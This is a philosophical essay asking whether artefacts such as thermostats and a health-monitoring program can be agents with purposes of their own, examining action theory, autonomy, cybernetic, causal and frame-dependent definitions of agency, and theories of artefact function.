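# Can artificial systems be agents, and can they have purposes of their own?

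## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with a very general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists disagree about whether an artefact, a thing people make for some use, can be an agent, and whether it can have purposes of its own. Everyday speech does not settle the matter. An observer might naturally say "it is trying to reach the warm spot" of a bacterium swimming toward the warmer end of a dish, a wheeled robot that steers by a heat sensor, or a program that moves a marker across a temperature map until it finds no higher number. But different things would have to hold in each case for the sentence to be literally true.

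The bacterium has no brain, and few people would say it thinks about warmth. But it is a chemical system that runs down in bad conditions, and the water's temperature affects whether it survives. If "trying" can mean steering one's interactions with the world in ways that affect one's own survival, the bacterium may literally be trying to reach the warm spot. The robot also steers, and it corrects its course if someone nudges it. If trying requires only that, the robot tries. But if it would last just as well in the cold corner, the warm spot is a target only because an engineer made it one. The program is a harder case because nothing in it gets warm, and the "spot" is a cell in a table that somebody has to read as a map. To say the program tries, one would have to count a search through numbers as an action and the table as surroundings.

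These cases raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the system acts or things merely happen to it, and the second is whose purposes it acts on.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) illustrates the first by comparing a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with a person who falls off it. Only the diver is acting, but apart from a split second at the edge, gravity, air and wind dominate both descents, and it would be hard to tell them apart using statistical measures of cause and effect.

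The same paper has a case in which the two questions get different answers. A cat draws her kitten close in winter. The kitten ends up in the warm spot, and warmth is good for it by a standard that its own body sets, because a kitten that gets too cold dies. But the mother is the one doing the warming. The purpose is the kitten's and the action is not. It is easy to find people in the reverse position: a removal man carries a piano to the third floor because the customer wants it there. He acts, and somebody else chose the goal. (He has presumably taken the goal on for the sake of his wages. Whether a robot can take on a goal in any comparable way is a good part of what is in dispute.)

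Some definitions of agency rule out that reverse position. Potter, in a thesis on agency in the natural sciences, defines an agent as something that selects and steers what it does in light of goals or reasons that belong to it. Barandiaran and his co-authors likewise count a system as an agent only if it acts by a standard that it generates, sustains or has made its own. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, borrows their account but accepts standards set by people as enough for a minimal kind of agency. So two writers can agree on every fact about the robot, including that its goal came from an engineer, and still disagree about whether it acts.

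### The standard theory of action

Philosophers of action have mostly started from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* starts with simpler cases: a fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which the fire does not, and a long tradition distinguishes both from a person making a phone call. Discussions of human action usually start with Wittgenstein's question of what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's upward movement. If someone tickles me in my sleep and my arm moves upward, apparently there is nothing beyond the movement.

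Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that intentional actions are the ones to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. If we keep asking him why, he answers that he is operating a pump, that he is pumping water into a house, and that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer describes what he is doing in a way that he would recognise. If he replied that he had no idea he was pumping water, then he would not be pumping it intentionally.

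In 1963, Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it also causes it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief a "primary reason". Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, and that pair would make sense of his trip too. On Davidson's view, the haircut is the reason he went because only the first pair caused him to go. Davidson and others later treated intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs, since a person can want clean teeth, know that dentists clean them, and stay at home until he intends to go.

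Anscombe and Davidson both treat intentional action as basic and explain action in general through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency calls this the standard conception. The standard theory, for which Davidson laid the groundwork, adds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is there because of a well-known difficulty. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he has not acted. One response, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, focuses less on what came before the movement and more on whether the agent guides it as it happens. This response is also the most favorable to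 machine agency, because engineers know how to build systems that guide their movements by feedback.

Even with the repair, the theory leaves it unclear whether the robot or the bacterium is an agent. It requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which most of its defenders take to be mental representations, that is, inner states that are about something. Is the reading on the robot's left-hand sensor a belief that it is warmer on the left? Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that one may attribute beliefs wherever doing so yields successful predictions, which leaves no obvious obstacle to attributing them to artefacts. But most defenders of the theory are realists, who hold that the system must really have inner states with the right content, and it is far from obvious that any robot does.

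Davidson's standard for agency was stricter than most. He held that having beliefs requires language and a grasp of the concept of belief, and that animals therefore have no beliefs. Since he also defined action in terms of intentional action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action takes him to be committed to saying that animals do not act at all. Anscombe, by contrast, allowed that animals act intentionally, though without the kind of intention that depends on words.

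An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Frankfurt's counterexample of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for it. Frankfurt thought the contrast between what a creature does and what happens to it was the same in spiders as in people. If so, as the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out, concepts that do not apply to spiders cannot explain that contrast. A follower of Davidson could answer that spiders may have intentions, a question that *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises using research on spider cognition. That answer is less appealing for smaller organisms. Fulda argues that if agency presupposes cognition, a bacterium must be either a mere automaton or a full-blown thinker, and it seems to be neither. He proposes to treat agency as a capacity to respond to what the surroundings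 offer, which requires no thinking. He denies that bacteria are mere machines because they are too adaptive, which leaves open how to classify a machine that adapts.

The more modest course is to keep the standard theory as an account of intentional agency and allow that there are simpler kinds. On that reading, a robot without beliefs would not act for reasons in the way Larry does, but it might still act.

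### Norms, laws and purposes

In place of desires, a simpler agent needs a goal or, more broadly, a norm, which is a standard by which a process or an action can succeed or fail. In simple cases "goal" and "norm" mean the same thing, and Barandiaran and colleagues use them interchangeably.

Norms differ from laws of nature in that they can be violated. Planets, as the same authors put it, cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature. If astronomers saw a planet leave its predicted path, they would look for an unseen mass or correct the theory, not conclude that the planet had made a mistake. A clock that loses ten minutes a day also obeys every law of physics, but it is a bad clock. The standard it fails to meet comes from the people who tell the time by it, not from physics.

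The clock's purpose is therefore *derived*, meaning that the clock has it because of the aims, uses or choices of some other agent. Makers and users may disagree about what a thing is for, and theories of artefact function offer ways to decide who is right. A system's *own* purpose, which philosophers also call intrinsic, is one it has because of how it is organised, whatever anyone else wants from it. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar distinction about identity. He held that people give an artefact its identity as one thing, while a living being's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

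A rough test of whether a thing has purposes of its own is to imagine that nobody takes an interest in it, and ask whether anything can still go wrong for it. Nothing has gone wrong if a clock then runs slow or stops, but a kitten alone in the snow is still in trouble.

A purpose can be a system's own without being chosen, since no kitten decides to need warmth. Being stored inside the system is not enough to make a purpose its own. An engineer wrote the target temperature into the robot's memory, and could have written a different one without making the robot any better or worse off.

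Two theories give unusual answers about where agents and purposes are found. *Enactivism* is the view that mind arises in the activity of a living or self-maintaining system as it keeps itself going and deals with its surroundings. Enactivists look for a system's own purposes in that self-maintenance. They count a system as an agent only if it marks itself off from its surroundings and adjusts its exchanges with them according to its own norms. The *extended mind* thesis is that tools outside the body, such as a notebook, can literally be part of a person's mind. If that is right, an artefact could be part of an agent without being an agent itself.

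### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call many machines autonomous, a word from the Greek for "self" and "law" that seems to imply that the machines govern themselves. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers used the word in artificial life, the field that tries to build or simulate lifelike systems. They found no agreed definition and sorted the uses into two groups.

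*Behavioural autonomy* concerns what a system does. Engineers usually say a robot has it if the robot can work without ongoing human intervention, perhaps with its power and computing on board. Some authors extend the term to remotely controlled vehicles on Mars, while others reserve it for systems that pursue goals. In all these senses, a system can be autonomous even if a designer decided what it is and what it is for. Froese and his co-authors advise reading the talk of goals and concerns in this literature as rather loose metaphor. One of their examples is a writer who says that humans and thermostats both have a single overriding concern, which is what to do next.

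*Constitutive autonomy*, also called organisational autonomy, concerns how a system holds together. In 1979 the biologist Francisco Varela defined a system with this kind of autonomy as a network of processes that depend on one another to continue and together form a recognisable unit. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together. A robot vacuum cleaner may go for months without supervision, but its wheels, battery and circuits do not produce or maintain one another, so it has only the first kind of autonomy. The kitten has only the second, because its body constantly makes and repairs itself but it is helpless without its mother.

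Varela meant his definition to apply beyond living things, so it does not rule out artefacts in advance, although Froese and colleagues concluded that no robot of their day met it. They also report that Varela thought a system either produces itself or does not, while others hold that a system can contribute to its own persistence to varying degrees, in which case an artefact might have a little organisational autonomy.

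Popa adopts only the behavioural sense from this distinction and asks whose goal an autonomous system pursues, a question she finds the engineering literature leaves open. She answers that people set the goal through the design or the research programme. A system may find sub-goals for itself, but these serve the goal that people gave it. If she is right, a machine's purposes could remain just as derived even as it needed less and less supervision.

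### Consciousness and responsibility

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it feels anything. The concept of agency appeals to Barandiaran and his colleagues partly because it lets researchers study behaving systems without first settling what a mind or a conscious being is. A being can also be conscious without acting, as when a patient under local anaesthetic lies awake during surgery.

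On most accounts, full moral responsibility is a further question too. Popa grants AI systems a sense of agency but denies them moral agency, and she traces responsibility for what they do to the people who design them and approve their use. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, rejects this separation of agency from responsibility. In his view, agency is not "out there" to be discovered. People ascribe it, and when they do, they are interested in whether the agent is responsible. A court may well want to know that about a machine, but the view has trouble as an account of acting in general. A cat certainly does something when she pulls her kitten in from the cold, and nobody holds her responsible for it.

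## A thermostat: definitions of agency that a simple controller can meet

A living-room thermostat is set to 20 °C. If the air at its sensor falls below 19.5 °C, a switch closes and the heater comes on. If the air rises above 20.5 °C, the switch opens and the heater goes off. In between, the switch stays as it was, which stops the heater from turning on and off every few seconds.

Suppose the room starts at 21 degrees on a winter evening with the heater off. The heater stays off as the room cools past 20, until the switch closes just under 19.5. The heater then warms the room until the switch opens just above 20.5, and the room starts cooling again. If someone opens a window, the room warms more slowly and the heater stays on longer, so the temperature still ends up near 20, unless the window lets out more heat than the heater can supply.

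Now someone turns the dial down to 15, which moves the thresholds to 14.5 and 15.5. A room at 20 degrees was on target and is now five degrees too warm, so the heater stays off until the room cools below 14.5. The people in the room will notice the difference, but it is hard to say what has changed for the thermostat apart from the position of one of its parts. It will last about as long at either setting, and the change doesn't make anything it needs harder to get.

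So the thermostat has a norm, since the heating can succeed or fail at keeping the room near 20 degrees, but the norm is derived. Several well-known definitions of agency also imply that the thermostat acts.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The oldest of these definitions came out of a weapons project. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a target state.

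With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this into a definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring what it is made of. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They argued that reaching a goal requires negative feedback at some point, meaning that the object's remaining error must control what it does next in a way that reduces the error. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully by this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition.

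The thermostat seems to meet this definition. The gap between the room's temperature and the setting determines whether the heater runs, and running the heater narrows that gap. But the unit on the wall only controls a boiler, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors class an object that merely controls outside energy as passive, like a bird soaring on the wind. The behaviour is active and purposeful if the object includes the boiler and its fuel, but neither if the object is the wall unit alone.

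The definition was scientifically useful. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings wider each time until it misses. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand also swings in growing arcs as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested from this similarity that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Someone who refused to describe machines and patients in the same words would have been less likely to think of this.

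They also called the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, which can mislead. They meant that closing in on a target is part of how the torpedo runs, whereas one can fire a gun at random. They did not mean that the torpedo has a purpose of its own in the way a kitten does, and a navy still decides which ships to sink. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this ambiguity to the behaviourist psychology of the time. He argues that the feedback account leaves out the agent in whom a goal must originate. The thermostat partly supports him, since feedback explains how the room reaches the temperature set on the dial but not why the dial is set to 20.

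### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett asked what it would take for a thermostat to have beliefs and desires. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour one can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing such states to it. *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its composition and the laws of physics (the *physical stance*). One can assume that it will work as designed (the *design stance*), which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals (the *intentional stance*). Dennett's thesis is that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if one can reliably predict much of its behaviour from the intentional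 stance.

The strategy correctly predicts that the thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett excludes the lectern in his lecture room, although the strategy seems to work on it too. In his example, the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which predicts that it will not move. But everyone already knew that it would do nothing, so ascribing the belief and desire adds no predictive power.

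An engineer might say the same of the thermostat, since she can learn nothing from talk of beliefs that she couldn't learn from the two thresholds. Dennett replies that whether something has beliefs cannot depend on how clever the observer is. If it did, Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Earth could truly say that people have no beliefs. These Martians would predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss something real if they did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

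The broker example suggests asking how many different movements by the thermostat would count as doing the same thing. There is only one, the closing of a switch. Dennett accepts that the thermostat is about as minimal a case as there can be. He grants it half a dozen beliefs, then removes most of their content because it has no concept of heat or boilers. The same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so its states are about this boiler only because somebody connected it to this boiler.

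Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could work in fewer other places. Eventually there is practically only one way to interpret its states, and at that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us, and he places the simple thermostat at the very bottom of the same scale.

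Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, prefers to exclude the thermostat. He proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, that description covers all the facts, and adding that the animal wants food explains nothing further. But if an animal gets food in many ways and in response to many kinds of cue, the episodes may have in common only that each was a chance to get food and the animal took it. The thermostat fails the condition because "below 19.5, the switch closes" covers everything it does.

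Bennett's version seems better to me. It keeps the objective part of Dennett's view, and it explains why people balk at the thermostat without appealing to what a thermostat is made of. Bennett says explicitly that the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts, and Dennett's fuel-buying device might well meet it. But the condition is for having beliefs and wants, and a system that lacked them might still act in some simpler way.

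More recently, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number that expresses how much assuming a system is pursuing a goal helps to predict its behaviour. The number is relative to a utility function (a score for each possible outcome), a family of such functions, or a set of variables that the system might be trying to influence. Someone has to choose these candidates, but calculating the number then requires no further judgement.

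### Definitions for people who build things

Computer scientists have mostly wanted a word for the things they build. In the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition because it has a sensor and a switch. So does a pocket calculator, if one views its keys as sensors and its display as an actuator. Russell and Norvig accept this because they offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else.

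In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition of an autonomous agent that would exclude ordinary software. They define one as a system that is part of an environment, senses and changes that environment over time, pursues "its own agenda", and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. A program that sorts a list of names and stops does not qualify, because its output does not affect its later input. A thermostat counts as a very simple robotic agent, with an environment described by a single variable, because the heat it calls for now changes the temperature it reads ten minutes later.

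Anyone can change the thermostat's agenda by turning the dial, so the agenda may not be its own. The thermostat meets the definition only if "its own" means that the device pursues the agenda without someone directing each step, which is again the engineer's sense of autonomy.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent by three features, none of which involves goals. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They added that a system has these features only at a *level of abstraction*, which is a chosen set of things to observe about it. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends the use of such levels as a general method in philosophy.

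At the level I have been using, which includes the air temperature, the dial and the switch, the thermostat is interactive. It is not autonomous, because the switch moves only when the temperature or the dial does, and it is hardly adaptable, because its rule changes only when a person changes it. An observer who records only the heater, however, will see it go on and off without a stimulus, and will eventually see the pattern change without a visible cause. At that level, the device could look like an agent. If this result seems to make the method absurd, Floridi and Sanders can answer that the method makes people state which observations their verdict depends on. Still, an obvious reason to prefer the fuller set of observations is that it includes the causes of the heater's behaviour.

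Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, noticed that the three features leave out goals. To classify commercial AI systems, they used those features and added a fourth, normativity, from Barandiaran and his co-authors. Their version requires only that goals guide the system's behaviour, and users can set those goals, which drops the original demand that the norm be the system's own. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, weakens the condition in a similar way. He reports that the norms must come from the system, then within a few pages finds that AI systems trivially meet the condition because people program them to fulfil a goal. By that reasoning, a thermostat meets it too. Longin later complains that the broad notion of agency covers every kind of artificial system and doesn't distinguish between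 them, but this is partly because he weakened the condition.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agency that the thermostat does not meet. A system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that links what it senses to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water effectively, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

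Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the squares are icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, these two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn of the change starts heading left. The mouse should also switch if the cheese's original probabilities stay the same but the probability of slipping rises to 0.75.

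The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose she changes the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the objectives behind them, given some strong assumptions. One of these, which real mice don't satisfy, is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

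For the thermostat, the corresponding experiment is to replace the heater with a cooler. At 19.4 degrees the switch still closes, but this now cools the room, so the switch stays closed and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and his co-authors conclude that it is not an agent. But if the designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

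This also explains how the thermostat can pass the feedback definition but fail the causal test. It corrects for changes in temperature, such as those an open window causes, but it cannot correct for a change in what its own switch does. The person who set the dial can adapt to such a change. If she turned the dial up and the room got colder, she would try turning it down or call someone. Under the causal test, her turning the dial is therefore an action, while the switch closing is not.

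*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a similar standard for what it calls functional agency. The system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A two-threshold thermostat has no obvious representation of how turning on the heater affects the temperature, unless its wiring counts, and the wiring cannot change by itself if that effect changes.

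The causal test improves on looking only at what a system does, but it shows only whether the system acts for an objective, not whose objective it is. A robot that could relearn its controls after they were reversed would pass, even if an engineer had chosen its goal. A bacterium too simple to cope with a reversal of its motor would be in the same position as the thermostat, with evolution in place of the designers. That seems the wrong result for anyone who thinks the bacterium swims for purposes of its own.

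### Agency relative to a frame

Definitions of agency may give so many different verdicts on a thermostat because no single fact settles whether it is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran's group, and argue that applying any of them requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

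An observer first has to decide where the system ends. As we have seen, the thermostat changes from passive to active when the boiler is included. Second, the observer has to choose which variables to include in a causal model. Kenton and his co-authors acknowledge that whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends on this choice. Third, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. The thermostat adapts in the sense that its output varies with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing its rule. Rosenblueth's definition and the causal test differ on which of these senses they use.

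The remaining choice, which Abel and colleagues think is perhaps the most important, concerns goals. Any system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. If the thermostat's sensor jams at 18 degrees, so that the heater never goes off, the device behaves exactly as if its goal were to keep the heater on. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A reward function that gives every outcome a score of zero is consistent with any behaviour, because no choice scores better than another. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

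The paper shows that these choices exist, but not that they are arbitrary, as it calls them. Whether a passenger on a train is moving depends on whether one measures from the carriage or the platform, but if she is about to step off, there is a good reason to measure from the platform. Similarly, someone about to connect a thermostat to an unfamiliar heating system has a good reason to ask Kenton's question instead of Rosenblueth's. Abel and his co-authors leave open how to choose between frames, and say that their argument is so far purely philosophical, without a formal definition or proof. They also accept that behaviour underdetermines goals only as long as nobody intervenes. A single intervention is enough for the jammed thermostat. If someone holds a match to the sensor and the heater stays on, the device is not regulating the temperature.

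### Who chooses the goal and the boundary

The permissive definitions are useful because they help people predict what things will do, often long before anyone understands the mechanism. They also give biologists, engineers and psychologists a shared vocabulary, which led to the guess about the cerebellum. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argued that no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and that of organisms had yet appeared, so there was no reason to study the two by different methods.

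The objection to these definitions is that they let an observer decide what a system's purpose is and where its boundary lies. If a purpose is whatever an observer may interpret a thing as pursuing, then nothing has a purpose in a world without observers, and a kitten in the snow is no worse off than a stopped clock. Likewise, if an agent's boundary is wherever someone finds it useful to draw one, there is no agent until someone draws it. Enactivists try to avoid this by looking for a boundary and a norm that the system produces through its own activity. Longin adds that if a system were an individual only because some observer marked it off, the observer would have to be an individual too, which would require a second observer, and so on without end.

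Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, replies that enactivists depend on observers as well, although he is sympathetic to their programme. Their favourite example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. They usually describe it as having one sensor, two ways of moving and a rule that connects them, and nothing in that mechanism distinguishes it from a designed machine. According to Cummins, the bacterium looks like an agent only once a scientist takes the cell's point of view and sees the swimming as serving its continued existence. He also returns to the cat that warms her kitten. If one treats the whole family as the system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family acts. Cummins concludes that there is no litmus test for telling goals that a system generates from goals imposed on it.

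I think he is right that an observer always has to pick out a system before asking anything about it. Longin's regress doesn't refute this, since it shows at most that observers cannot be what makes every individual an individual. But picking out a system does not determine what the observer finds. A biologist who chooses to study the cell rather than the drop of water around it still does not choose whether the cell falls apart without sugar. Similarly, calling a cat and her kittens one system does not make them maintain themselves as one, and Cummins concedes in a footnote that they may be a poor candidate.

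The thermostat's goal doesn't depend on the observer either. A visitor who watched the room stay near 20 degrees and said the thermostat was aiming for 15 would be wrong, and could check by looking at the dial. The objection tends to confuse describing a device with setting it, which are different roles even when one person does both. But however the visitor describes the system, nothing about the thermostat makes 20 a better setting for it than 15, and the reason for preferring 20 has to come from whoever set the dial.

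## A health-monitoring program: purposes given by makers and users

One person set the thermostat's dial, so it was clear whose standard the device had to meet. Software often has to serve several groups who want different things. Popa builds her argument about artificial agency around such a program, which uses machine learning to monitor a person's mental health and give them information and advice. When the signs are ambiguous, it may err on the side of caution by overestimating the risk of self-harm.

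Suppose the program urges someone to seek help who was never at risk. If it is supposed to alert only people at risk, it has failed. But Popa notes that overestimating risk makes sense if the overall goal is to get people to seek help, in which case some needless alerts are expected. An engineer who traced every calculation behind the alert would know exactly how it was produced, but not whether it was a mistake.

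An invented example shows how far the verdicts can differ. Suppose 1,000 people use the program and 20 of them are at risk. The program scores each user and alerts the user and a local clinic if the score passes a threshold. With a high threshold, it flags 15 of the 20 people at risk and 50 who are not. With a low threshold, it flags 19 of the 20 and 200 who are not.

The maker wants at least nine in ten of the people at risk to get an alert. The clinic wants to phone every flagged person within a week, and its staff can make 100 calls in that time. The high threshold produces 65 alerts, which the clinic can handle, but it misses a quarter of the people at risk. The low threshold misses only one person but produces 219 alerts. With the low threshold, the program therefore meets the maker's aim but fails the clinic's. Both judgments are about the same code and the same users, so examining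 the program more closely would not show who is right.

The high threshold protects the clinic's staff and also helps the clinic reach more people at risk. If the clinic picks 100 of the low threshold's 219 names at random, it will reach about nine people at risk on average (100 × 19/219), whereas with the high threshold it would reach all 15 who are flagged. The maker can reply that the alert also goes to the user, who may find help elsewhere. Lowering the threshold finds four more people at risk but sends 150 more needless alerts, or 37.5 for each extra person found, and someone has to judge whether that is worth it. A statistician who cared only about how many users the program classifies correctly would prefer the high threshold, which gets 945 right against 799 for the low one, but would rate a program that never sent an alert even higher, since it would get 980 right.

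### Where an artefact's function comes from

An artefact's *function* is what it is supposed to do, and the simplest theory is that its maker decides this. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes the view that an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be, where "author" covers inventors, designers and builders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives Karen Neander's version, in which a thing has a function as soon as a designer selects it in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. On this view, the health program's function from its first day is to get people to seek help, even if nobody ever follows its advice. The clinic may dislike the maker's aim, but it cannot say on that basis that the program fails to perform its function.

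But users have intentions too. On Neander's account, a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the shoe the function of driving nails. If any intention is enough to give a thing a function, it is hard to distinguish what the thing is for from what somebody once did with it. We need that distinction to talk about failure, because a shoe that breaks while driving a nail was not faulty. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, considers the maker's-intention account fatally flawed and argues for a historical one.

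In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) explain an object's function through how people use it. A *use plan* is a series of actions, some involving objects, that a person takes to reach a goal, such as filling a coffee pot with water and a filter with grounds. Someone can justifiably say that an object has a certain capacity as its function, relative to a plan, if she meets three conditions. She must believe that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it, she must be able to justify those beliefs, and she must have either passed the plan on to others or received it along with an assurance that its designer held the same beliefs.

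This account works well for new uses. Aspirin is a painkiller in a plan to relieve a headache, and a blood thinner in a plan to prevent clots with a small daily dose. In the invented example, the maker's plan is for users to follow the program's advice, and the clinic's plan is for a nurse to handle the alerts by phone. Houkes and Vermaas see designing as mainly constructing and communicating a plan, so a clinic that writes a procedure for its nurses is designing something, even if it never changes the code.

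Plans also come with standards. The chapter *Use Plans* singles out effectiveness and efficiency. These conflict here because the program finds more people with the low threshold, but it takes about 11.5 alerts to find each one, compared with 4.3 with the high threshold.

Houkes and Vermaas count a use as proper, rather than improvised, if it follows a plan that has social backing, typically because recognised designers produced it. People sometimes open paint cans with screwdrivers, but that does not make a screwdriver a paint-can opener. Malfunction is possible because following the recognised plan does not guarantee success. Sometimes several plans have backing. The rules reserve the Rhine's water for industrial cooling along some stretches and for swimming along others. If a health authority had approved both the maker's instructions and the clinic's procedure, the program would have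 no single purpose. Houkes and Vermaas find this relativism curious but do not think it refutes their account, which seems reasonable, since the maker and the clinic use the program for different things.

### Functions from a history of copying

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing's function depends on the past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can have a *proper function*. It may be a copy of earlier things and exist because of what they did. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts' pumping helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. Or it may come from something whose own function is to bring about a result by producing things like it, in which case Millikan calls its function *derived*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been.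 The new shade is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings.

In Millikan's view, human intentions also have the function of producing what they aim at. The first version of the health program therefore has a derived proper function from its designers' intentions. If it sells because its alerts lead people to get help, later versions have that function directly, as copies of something that worked. ("Derived" is narrower here than in "derived purpose". Can openers have a long history of successful copying, but their purpose still comes from people who want cans opened.)

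When a clinic starts using the alerts as a call list, it does not at first change what the program was copied for. But if clinics keep buying the program for this use, and the company keeps producing new versions because of those sales, supplying call lists becomes one of the program's functions, whether or not the designers like it. An account based on why things are copied explains such slow changes in use better than one based only on the inventor's intentions. It explains fertility talismans less well, since people have copied them for centuries although none ever worked.

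Millikan's theory works best for things that cannot do their job. A can opener that cannot open a can is still for opening cans, and a deaf ear is still for hearing. Millikan (2021) adds in *Biofunctions* that something without a defect can also fail, because conditions that used to support its performance are missing. She notes that biological traits usually have a series of functions, from near to distant, each of which helps bring about the next. The health program's functions might be to flag a user, to get the user to ask for help, and to get the user that help. If the clinic has no one free to call, the program can flag the user normally and still fail to get the user help.

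In Millikan's sense, a function belongs to a thing because of its history, not because of how it is organised now. She chose the word "proper" for its Latin sense of "one's own", which may misleadingly suggest that artefacts have purposes of their own. She accepts that if a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by accident, its heart would not be for pumping blood, just as fool's gold is not gold. Likewise, a chance copy of the health program would have no function, and no alert it sent could be a mistake. But a chance double of the kitten would still freeze in the snow. Even if Millikan is right about what hearts and can openers are for, cold must be bad for the double for some reason other than its history.

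### Failures that are not malfunctions

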